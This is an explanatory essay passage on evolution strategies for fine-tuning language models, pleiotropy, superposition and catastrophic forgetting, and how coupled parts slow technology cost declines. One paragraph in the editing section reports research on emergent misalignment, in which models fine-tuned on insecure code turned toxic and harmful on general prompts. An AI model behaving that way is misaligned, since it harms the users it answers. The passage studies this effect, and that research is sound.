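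If the required population size depends on effective dimension, larger models may not need larger populations. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. The choice between 16, 32 and 64 copies mattered much less for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. If the required population size grew with parameter count, we would expect the opposite pattern, but three models from one family cannot establish a trend.

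*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the number of copies needed also depends on how finely graded the reward is, and that training stalls when there are too few copies for their reward scores to differ. Standardising the scores can make this worse in small populations. With two copies, the standardised scores are always +1 and −1, however small the difference between the original scores.

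*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that applying evolution strategies directly to all the parameters of a large language model is ineffective and unstable, because the update consists almost entirely of sideways movement, and that the search should take place in a smaller space. Dailey and colleagues describe the same geometry, but the two papers disagree about whether the sideways movement does harm. The successful runs suggest that it usually does little harm to the task being trained, but the evidence is less reassuring for the model's other abilities.

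### Costs and comparisons with reinforcement learning

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Countdown with evolution strategies and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test that was not part of the training. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. When the model was trained with GRPO instead, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. Drift that doesn't lower accuracy on the training task can still damage the model's other abilities, because a direction that is flat for one task may not be flat for others.

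They also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about which method learns the new task better. GRPO came out ahead in seven of their eight comparisons, which covered two models and four tasks. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown:

| Model and study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
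| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The largest differences are in the GRPO results, which suggests that the earlier comparison used a weak version of GRPO. Abdi and colleagues mention this possibility, along with differences in settings and in how the teams scored answers.

The April 2026 comparison by Hoy and colleagues is more favourable to evolution strategies on accuracy. On four tasks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, evolution strategies beat GRPO on three after 100 steps and on all four after 300. But Hoy and colleagues estimate that the 100-step runs took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and the 300-step runs 11 times as much.

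They then trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 steps of evolution strategies for each. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Random drift therefore risks damaging other abilities, though it does not damage all of them, and the more targeted gradient updates largely avoided such damage on general knowledge.

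### Pretraining without gradients

The main limit on these results is that all of the language models had already been pretrained with gradients. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network starts from random parameters and learns to predict text. It may be why the effective dimension is low. *Neural Thickets* suggests that pretraining places a model in a broad basin where many nearby parameter settings work about equally well, so that random changes are unlikely to break it.

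Attempts to pretrain without gradients have gone much less well. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model from scratch with a method that, like Nesterov's, estimates the gradient from slopes along random directions. The loss stalled near 8.5, whereas with AdamW, the standard gradient-based method, it fell below 3.0 in the same number of steps.

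Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of parameters. With d parameters, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which would be 1 for a perfect estimate, is typically about √(2/πd), or 0.00004 here. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with 30 copies succeeds even though the cosine is only about 0.00007. Averaging over more copies may help somewhat, but pretraining more likely fails because it has to change far more of what the network does, so many more directions matter.

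*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, the best-known attempt with large populations. It pretrained a small language model that used only 8-bit whole numbers, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a small transformer trained with backpropagation. But the largest population needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Both losses are also poor compared with the AdamW result of Ma and colleagues, which works out at roughly 1 bit per byte, though on different text.

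In September 2026, research on this problem still used very small models. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, worked mainly with models of about 8 million parameters. They point out that the computation per step grows with the square of the parameter count, because a larger model needs proportionally more trials and each trial takes more computation. This scaling closely resembles evolution's cost of complexity.

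Their remedy is to make the model modular by splitting it into separate experts, each with its own loss and its own portion of the text, so that noise in one expert no longer obscures the effect of changes in another. In a test with four experts, this cut the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of 4.02, close to the predicted 4. With a similar budget and total size, a model with two experts reached a loss of 1.76 nats per byte (about 2.5 bits), while undivided models reached 2.00 to 2.11. The drawback is that the experts cannot learn shared representations together.

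As of late 2026, nobody appears to have pretrained a competitive language model by random perturbation alone. Ma and colleagues combined it with exact gradient descent, using random trials to estimate curvature and rescale the steps. With this method, a 770-million-parameter model reached a given loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5.

### How blind natural selection is

Natural selection resembles evolution strategies more closely than the mutate-and-select rule, because it acts on a whole population at once. Orr's model omits much of this, since mutations in it spread one at a time. In 1979 the evolutionary geneticist Russell Lande derived an equation for the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

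Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, and β is the selection gradient, which gives how fast the logarithm of average fitness rises as each average trait increases. G is a table of the heritable variance of each trait and the heritable covariance of each pair. Individual mutations are still random, but the population moves along the gradient, adjusted for its heritable variation.

Pleiotropy can make adaptation much slower in some directions than in others. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, because many genes affect both. If selection favours increasing both traits with a slope of 1, each rises by 1.8 units. If it favours increasing one and decreasing the other equally strongly, each changes by only 0.2 units, one ninth as much.

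Evolution strategies have the same structure, except that the programmer chooses noise with equal variance in every direction and no covariance. The average update therefore closely follows the gradient. The random walk along flat directions also corresponds to genetic drift, the chance changes in a population that selection does not control. Hoy and colleagues note that researchers have found similar dynamics in the evolution of an influenza virus.

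Recombination, the mixing of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, makes evolution more like averaging than picking a winner. When two helpful mutations arise in different individuals, recombination allows descendants to inherit both. Otherwise the mutations compete, and one lineage usually has to acquire both by mutation. Recombination also places each gene variant alongside many combinations of other genes, so whether the variant spreads depends more on its average effect and less on which individual it happened to arise in.

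Evolution still has much more limited access to a gradient than a training algorithm does. A population can respond to selection only in directions where it has heritable variation, and selection tends to use up that variation. New variation depends on random mutation, so Fisher's problem applies again.

How serious Fisher's problem is depends on the effective number of traits. The biologists Guillaume Martin and Thomas Lenormand extended Fisher's model in 2006 to allow mutation and selection to act unequally on different traits and in correlated ways. Mutations then have the range of fitness effects that one would expect in an organism with far fewer independent traits. The effective number is

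(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where each λ is the combined strength of mutation and selection in one independent direction. This has the same form as the measure that Dailey and colleagues apply to networks. If 10 directions have a strength of 1 and 990 have a strength of 0.01, the organism behaves as if it had about 39 traits instead of 1,000. In Fisher's formula with r/z = 0.1, that raises the chance that a mutation helps from 6% to 38%.

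Martin and Lenormand also compared measured mutation effects across species and found that the distributions differed only slightly between the bacterium *E. coli* and the far more complex nematodes and fruit flies. They concluded that complexity may have a cost, but a much weaker one than earlier theory had suggested. The inference is indirect because it relies on how widely the mutations' fitness effects vary rather than on measurements of the traits themselves.

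## Neurons that serve many features at once

Neural networks have something similar to pleiotropy. One neuron often contributes to many unrelated abilities, so a change to its weights (the parameters that connect it to other neurons) can alter all of them. How much harm this does depends on how much the abilities overlap and whether training accounts for the side effects.

### Features and superposition

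A neuron produces one number for each input, called its activation. A layer of m neurons therefore turns each input into a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is in French. Networks seem to represent many features as directions in this space, so a stronger feature moves the point further in that feature's direction.

Some neurons respond to a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated features, especially in language models. Researchers call these multi-feature neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies one possible cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, so when a network represents more than m features there, some of their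 directions must overlap.

Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features whose directions are at right angles in a layer of two neurons. If both directions lie at 45° to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions don't overlap.

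The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it to m numbers and tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

The result depends on sparsity, meaning how often each feature is zero. When all 20 features are always active, a model with five dimensions represents the five most important at right angles and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, the model represents more of them, at first by placing some in opposite pairs that share a dimension, and later by using more complicated arrangements. Without the ReLU, it never represents more than five, however sparse the features are.

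Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which shows why sparsity matters. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. If each is independently active with probability p, the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and ignoring the second gives an error of p. When p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of 50. Sharing is worse when p is above one half.

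### How much overlap disturbs a readout

Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and fᵢ its direction, with length 1. Measuring how far the layer's activation extends along fᵢ gives

aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ).

The readout for feature i is the feature's own strength plus interference from every other active feature. Each of those features adds its strength times its overlap with feature i. The overlap fᵢ · fⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions.

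Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 other features are active with a strength of 1, the total disturbance is typically about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16, because their overlaps are as often negative as positive and partly cancel. A feature with a strength of 1 is still easy to detect. With 1,000 other active features, the disturbance rises to about 0.49, and the readout becomes unreliable.

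The size of the disturbance depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the network stores. This is more favourable than in Fisher's model, where every mutation disturbs all n traits.

Training cannot reduce the average overlap much. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared overlaps of all ordered pairs, for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions. With ten times as many features as dimensions and m = 4,096, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0148, only slightly below the 0.0156 of random directions. But training can arrange the features so that those that overlap rarely occur together.

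### The analogy with pleiotropy

In many layers of a language model, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, called its output vector, and the layer adds up the results. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* that switching a neuron off removes its contribution to every feature it serves. A random change to a neuron that serves many features would therefore resemble a mutation in a pleiotropic gene.

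A gradient step is different because, as with conflicting tasks, it accounts for both the harm and the benefit of a change before the weights are updated. Suppose raising one weight slightly would reduce the loss on translation by 3 units and increase the loss on arithmetic by 2. If the training data cover both equally, the net benefit is 1 unit, so training raises the weight. It can also adjust other weights in the same step to limit the harm to arithmetic.

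If the data cover only translation, however, the gradient reflects a benefit of 3 units and no harm. Pleiotropy can therefore still harm abilities that matter but that the current training data do not test.

Natural selection has less of this problem with abilities that an organism needs now, because every generation has to use all of them to survive. It does not preserve abilities that the organism no longer needs, as in cave fish that lost their eyes over many generations in the dark. A language model can similarly lose abilities that fine-tuning does not test, but its developers usually still want them.

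### Why new training erases old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. It can happen under gradient descent as well as under evolution strategies, where random drift adds to it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting in terms of individual features. New training can rotate a feature's vector towards others, which increases their overlap, or shorten it, which they call fading. It can also leave the feature intact but misaligned with the later computations that use it.

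They measure how exclusively a layer represents a feature by its capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

where φᵢ is the feature's direction multiplied by the strength with which the layer represents it, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 with an overlap of 0.5 each have a capacity of 0.8. If one fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, while the other's rises to 0.94. Fading matters more when features overlap, because the signal shrinks relative to the interference.

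In a simplified model where the features are known, Masip and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how two tasks share features. If the new task activates none of the old task's features, the gradient doesn't change those features. Forgetting is worst when the new task activates the old features but uses them differently or doesn't need them. This could explain why earlier studies found that moderately similar tasks interfere more than very similar or very different ones.

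Their test on a real network gives less support to the idea that overlap is the main cause. They trained a vision transformer on five two-class image-recognition tasks in turn and tracked its most important features. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell, but the overlap between features stayed largely stable while the features faded. Rebuilding the readouts to match the changed features restored accuracy on the first task but only marginally on the others, so misaligned readouts were not the main cause either. Overlap did increase in a second version of the experiment. Both tests were small, and the method of finding features is approximate.

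In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran more controlled tests on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts such as the capitals of states and the languages of books, 8,000 of which it already knew and 8,000 of which it did not. They then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the fine-tuning format did not cause the drop.

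The cause could have been a lack of storage space, a learned habit of answering whether or not the model knew the answer, or interference between similar facts. To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model learned both sets completely. At a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while the random identifiers reduced it by no more than 4.

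This is hard to explain by a general shortage of space or a habit of answering, since both sets contained equally many new facts in the same format. With 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues also varied how closely the invented names resembled real ones. They measured the similarity between the model's representations of invented and real places before any fine-tuning:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
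|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation applies the interference formula to learning. Training the model to connect Bergadena with Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between its representations of the two places. As the model learns many new facts, these pushes add up until it ranks Greece or another country above Italy for Milan. It takes more of them to change an old answer that the model holds with more confidence.

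The experiment is strong evidence for interference, but not specifically for superposition. The similarities in the table are far larger than 0.016, and they increase with resemblance to real city names. A model that represents cities similarly can apply what it learns about one city to others, so some of this overlap is probably useful. Removing it could reduce forgetting but also make the model worse at generalising.

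Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, argue that narrow fine-tuning also creates new overlap between features. In varied pretraining text, any two features rarely occur together, so the network can keep their directions nearly at right angles. A narrow dataset may contain two features together in almost every example. The network then loses almost nothing by merging them into one direction halfway between the two, and the merger frees a dimension, which reduces interference with other features.

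The damage appears on general text that contains feature a but not b. The merged direction turns an input of strength 1 in a into 0.5 of a and 0.5 of b. The false signal for b makes words associated with b more likely, so a wrong word can become the model's top prediction where the right word was only slightly more probable.

To counter this, Chen and colleagues added a penalty that limits how much the margins between the right word and its competitors can change. In three tests on Qwen2.5-7B, this led to 26% to 35% fewer new cases of a wrong word overtaking the right one than the other methods averaged. The result supports the theory's last step, that small shifts flip the model's predictions, but it does not show that merged features caused the shifts. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that much of the relevant overlap exists before fine-tuning.

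### Editing and emergent misalignment

Developers sometimes edit a model directly to correct a fact or remove a memorised passage. Hakimi and colleagues change a few neurons' output vectors instead of switching the neurons off. Their method calculates the change that best lowers the score of one word while altering the scores of all others as little as possible.

They tested the method on 634 passages that the language model OLMo-7B could reproduce. After at most five changes to output vectors per passage, 24% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 32% for the closest earlier method, which made about 75 times as many changes. But changing a neuron's output vector changes its effect everywhere the model uses that neuron. The edits varied in how well they removed a passage without harming other behaviour, both between models and over longer sequences of edits.

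Edits that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose each edit shifts the readout of an unrelated fact by 0.016 in a random direction, and the fact's own signal has a strength of 1. The accumulated disturbance is about 0.16 after 100 edits and as large as the signal after 4,096. If each edit shifts the readout by 0.1 instead, the disturbance matches the signal after only 100 edits. In 2024 Chenhui Hu and colleagues derived an interference term of this kind for methods that edit facts, and concluded that long sequences of edits fail because stored facts overlap.

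Narrow training can also change a model's general behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then not only wrote insecure code but also behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

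The educational control suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the change. Plausibly, the model uses some of the same features for harmful intent in code and in conversation, and fine-tuning strengthened them. This would resemble pleiotropy more than random overlap does, because one internal cause would have several related effects, and keeping unrelated features apart would not prevent them.

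### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to mix old data into the new training set, so that the gradient again reflects harm to old abilities. But the mixture can miss rare features. If a feature appears in one of every million examples, a mixture of 10,000 examples has only a 1% chance of including it. Chen and colleagues derive how much data is needed to cover every feature. For this feature, a 95% chance of inclusion takes about 3 million examples. Protecting the rarest features could take as much data as pretraining did.

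Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. They then taught the model new facts while penalising changes in its output probabilities relative to the copy. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. The penalty applied only to the training examples, so the protection must have spread to old facts outside them, presumably through the same overlap that spreads the damage.

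Restricting the parameters themselves worked less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried several methods, including penalties on moving parameters away from their earlier values. Accuracy on old facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Such a penalty limits how far the parameters move, but a small move in one direction can do more damage than a large move in another.

Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, preserved 93% accuracy on old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This method is therefore useful mainly when fine-tuning should change a model's style or format but not its knowledge.

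On 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following data, self-distillation limited the drop in performance on old facts to 1.7 points from the peak, compared with 7.4 for standard fine-tuning. A judge model also preferred its answers slightly more often. Training only the attention layers limited the drop to 0.9 points, but the judge preferred those answers less often.

Null-space editing samples inputs related to old knowledge and allows only weight changes that preserve a layer's output for those inputs. If the layer multiplies an input h by a weight matrix W, a change ΔW preserves the output when ΔW h = 0. Some training methods apply the same restriction to every gradient step.

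The restriction uses up dimensions, and Chen and colleagues note that no change is possible once the protected directions fill the space. Protecting 100 new directions for each task in a layer with 4,096 dimensions would leave none free after 41 tasks. Practical methods therefore often allow small effects along less important directions, which reintroduces some interference. The method also protects only the kinds of input in its sample.

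Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Mixing in general data gave an average accuracy of 66.8% on 44 general tests. A gradient-based method reached 67.7%, and their own penalty on shifting margins reached 68.3%, using about 1.3 times the computation of standard fine-tuning. These gains are small, and Chen and colleagues say only that the variance between runs was below 0.03, which is too loose a limit to rule out chance in this comparison. However, the penalty also scored highest on most of their other models and tasks.

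Another approach is to reduce the overlap between features directly. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, inserted a sparse autoencoder into the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 65,536. The researchers penalised overlap between the features' directions and then adapted the rest of the model to these features.

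The researchers tested how cleanly they could change one feature by replacing the feature for one man's name with that for another in mathematics problems. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly, but this is a weak test of side effects because the name does not affect the arithmetic. A more direct measure, the share of the original answer's text that remained after the swap, rose only from 76.3% to 77.3% with the strongest penalty and was lower with the weaker ones.

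Geometry also limits how much this approach can reduce overlap. With 65,536 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap cannot fall below about 0.020, and random directions would give 0.021. A penalty can remove the extra overlap that comes from related features, but hardly any of the rest.

### Whether larger models suffer less

Wider layers leave more room between directions. Liu and colleagues, who linked superposition to scaling laws, studied four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between the vectors each model uses to choose the next word. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the layer's width m, as the geometry predicts. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell almost as fast, in proportion to m^(−0.91).

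This improvement is real, but it requires many more parameters. Typical overlap falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times the width. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in one well-known family of models grows as about m^2.5, so four times the width requires about 33 times as many parameters. The similar exponents do not prove that overlap causes the loss, since other explanations of scaling laws can produce similar curves.

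The benefit also depends on how many features the larger model has active at once. With k other features active at unit strength, the disturbance is about √(k/m). A layer four times as wide halves the disturbance if k stays the same. If k also quadruples, the disturbance does not change, although the model can represent much more about each input.

Liu and colleagues measured loss on text, not forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues' model of forgetting predicts that extra dimensions help, because the accumulated disturbance to an old fact becomes smaller relative to the network's confidence in it. But similar facts may still overlap however wide the layer is, because their similarity comes from what they have in common rather than from a lack of space. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same general pattern of forgetting in models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

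Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the added depth may make them forget more. In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, adding layers made forgetting much worse when tasks shared features, and caused some forgetting even when they did not. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later one, so a feature is preserved only if all the layers that produce it stay coordinated.

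## How interacting parts slow the improvement of technologies

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of making an airplane fell as a power of the number built. Researchers have since found similar curves for many other products. Each doubling of total production typically cuts the unit cost by about 20%, but some technologies improve much faster than others. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) proposed that the rate of improvement depends on how many parts of a design have to change together.

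### The model

In the model, a design has n parts, which can be physical components or steps in a process. Each part has a cost, and the cost of the design is their sum. Changing one part affects the costs of d parts, including itself. For example, replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt changes the cost of moving boxes and may also change the cost of packing and loading them.

In each attempt at improvement, the designer picks a part at random and draws new costs for all d parts in its group, regardless of their current costs. The designer keeps all the new versions if the group's total cost falls, and otherwise keeps all the old ones.

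In the simplest case, each new cost is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the group's current total cost, C, is at most 1. If d = 1, the chance that a redraw lowers the total is C. If d = 2, the chance is C²/2, the area of the triangle where the two new costs add up to less than C. If d = 3, it is C³/6, the volume of the corresponding pyramid. In general, the chance is C^d/d!, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d.

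When each part costs 0.1, one redraw in 10 succeeds at d = 1, about one in 220 at d = 3, and one in 3.6 million at d = 10. Once each part's cost has fallen to 0.05, the odds drop to one in 20, about one in 1,800, and one in 3.7 billion.

A successful redraw saves, on average, a fixed share of C. The average saving per attempt is therefore proportional to C × C^d. The full model also includes γ, the difficulty of improving a single part: the chance that a new cost falls below a small value c is proportional to c^γ. If γ = 1, a draw below 0.1 happens 10% of the time, and if γ = 2, only 1% of the time. The total cost c then changes with the number of attempts t as

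dc/dt ≈ −K c^(γd + 1),

where K is a constant for a given design. After many attempts, the solution approaches

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

Each halving of the cost therefore multiplies the total number of attempts by 2^(γd). With γ = 1, the results are:

| Parts that change together (d) | Increase in total attempts for each halving of cost | Fall in cost from 1,000 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000-fold |
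| 3 | 8 times | 10-fold |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 2-fold |

Costs typically fall 20% with each doubling of production, which corresponds to γd ≈ 3 if improvement attempts rise in proportion to production. The exponent depends only on the product of γ and d, so a cost history alone cannot show whether a technology improves slowly because its parts are coupled or because each part is hard to improve.

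The number of parts, n, affects only K, which is proportional to 1/n because each attempt works on one group of parts. A design with twice as many parts needs about twice as many attempts to reach any given fraction of its original cost, and it takes longer to settle into the power law. Once it does, halving the cost again multiplies the number of attempts by the same factor as for the smaller design.

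### Bottlenecks

Real designs have groups of different sizes, and a part may belong to several groups. In the long run, a part improves mainly through the smallest group that contains it, because changes to small groups are the most likely to succeed. Parts whose smallest group is large therefore improve slowly, and the slowest part eventually accounts for most of the total cost. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that part's smallest group the design complexity, d*, which replaces d in the exponent.

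In a hypothetical design with four parts, A to D, changing A or D affects no other part, changing B also affects A, and changing C affects all the others. C can improve only when all four parts change, so d* = 4, even though the average group of parts that change together has two members. If changing D also affected C, then C could improve through a group of two, and d* would fall to 2. In this model, an extra connection can therefore speed up long-run progress.

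Bottlenecks also affect how steady progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven parts, running each 50,000 times. In one design, four parts shared the worst value, 2, and their improvements averaged out, so the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, a single part had a value of 4 and the rest had 2 or less. That part's cost came to dominate the total, which stayed almost flat for long periods and then dropped sharply when a rare attempt succeeded.

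The parts of a product that improve more slowly can make up a growing share of its cost, even when every part improves steadily. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes this for electrolyser stacks, the devices that split water to make hydrogen. Suppose a product has two parts that each make up half its cost, and with each doubling of production, one gets 20% cheaper and the other 5%. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 12.5%. After ten doublings, the slower part makes up 85% of the cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by only about 7%.

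### Comparison with the biological result

Fisher's universal pleiotropy corresponds to d = n, so the number of traits sets the penalty. McNerney and colleagues separate the design complexity, d, from the number of parts, n. A machine with 10,000 parts and a design complexity of 3 therefore has the same long-run exponent as a machine with three parts that all affect one another. Adding parts still slows progress, but only in proportion to n.

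However, coupling slows improvement more in the technology model. The mutate-and-select rule on Fisher's bowl needs the same number of trials for every halving of the distance, provided the steps shrink as the optimum gets closer. In the technology model, every halving takes many times more attempts than the last, because redraws take no account of the current design. As the design improves, new attempts get no better, so they are less likely to beat it.

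### Designers who do better than chance

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than random redraws by using knowledge of science, engineering and earlier designs. How much better depends on what the designer knows.

If a designer can simulate 1,000 random candidates for the price of building one, the effect is the same as making 1,000 times as many attempts. According to the table, this makes the cost 10 times lower at d = 3 but only 2 times lower at d = 10. The exponent does not change, so the advantage of fast trial and error still shrinks as more parts interact.

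Knowledge that narrows the search around the current design helps much more. If the designer can restrict each part's new cost to between zero and twice its current cost, a redraw has a one-half chance of lowering the total, for any d and however low the cost falls. The cost then falls exponentially, with each halving taking about the same number of attempts.

However, this requires the designer's foresight to improve along with the design. The restriction excludes nothing when a part costs 0.5, but when the part costs 0.01, the designer has to rule out 98% of its possible versions in advance. For a group of three parts that each cost 0.01, only 8 in a million combinations remain.

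Partial foresight reduces the number of parts left to chance. If a designer can reliably choose good versions of seven parts in a group of ten but has to guess the other three, each halving multiplies the attempts by 8 instead of 1,024. But a few unpredictable side effects can still account for most of the remaining difficulty.

Designers could also improve on the model's rule by keeping only the beneficial part of a change. Suppose a redraw lowers one part's cost from 0.3 to 0.1 but raises another's from 0.3 to 0.6. The total rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the model rejects both changes. A designer who could keep only the first would reduce the total to 0.4. If designers could always do this, each part would improve independently and the exponent would be 1/γ for any d.

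*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models a similar process. Each attempt has many independent components, and for each component a person either tries a new version or reuses the best one from the last k attempts. If k is too small, people lose good versions and quality soon stops improving. Above a threshold, quality keeps rising as a power law, and remembering a few attempts works as well as remembering all of them.

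Their data included 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The time between failed attempts shrank roughly as the model predicts among applicants who eventually succeeded, but did not shrink significantly among those who never did. This supports the idea that people build on parts of earlier failures. But the model assumes that the components are independent, which is not true of a coupled design, such as a factory where a new conveyor belt is useless without a new floor plan.

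Designers can also change which parts affect one another. With γ = 1, reducing d from 10 to 3 cuts the factor for each halving from 1,024 to 8. McNerney and colleagues hold the connections fixed but note that real improvements often come from modifying them. In MIT News's coverage of the paper, the innovation economist Koen Frenken said research budgets should also pay for simplifying existing technologies, so that people learn faster how to improve them.

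Jessika Trancik, one of the authors, later led a project that applied this idea to rooftop solar power. MIT's *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* (2020) used tables showing which components and people affect which others to compare ordinary systems with standardised "plug-and-play" designs. The plug-and-play designs had fewer interactions, and the researchers concluded that these designs could reduce costs such as installation labour and finding customers. The savings were projected, so the project does not show that costs fall faster once designers remove interactions.

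Physics limits how well designers can isolate a technology's components from one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) draws on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that carry significant power. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can largely keep their components from interacting. In the machines, efficient power transfer requires matching the electrical properties of connected components, which couples them. Power also produces side effects such as waste heat, and limits on size and weight often force one component to serve several functions.

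### Evidence from real technologies

The most direct test would compare the design complexity of many technologies with how fast they have improved, but the data are scarce. Basnet and Magee looked for detailed tables of the interactions between parts and apparently found only one for a technology whose improvement rate they knew.

They therefore used patents. Their 2016 theory assumes that the supply of usable ideas grows exponentially as inventors combine old ideas into new ones. This growth offsets the rising number of attempts that each improvement needs, so performance also grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to 1/d. If the supply of ideas grows by 12% a year and nothing else differs, a technology with d = 1 improves by about 12% a year and one with d = 3 by about 4%.

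Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether interactions between parts slow improvement, using 27 technologies that improved by between 3% and 65% a year. After reading 60 patents, they chose six words that often signal unwanted interactions, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", and counted them in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the annual improvement rate and the inverse of the count. In 20 random subsets of 14 technologies each, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

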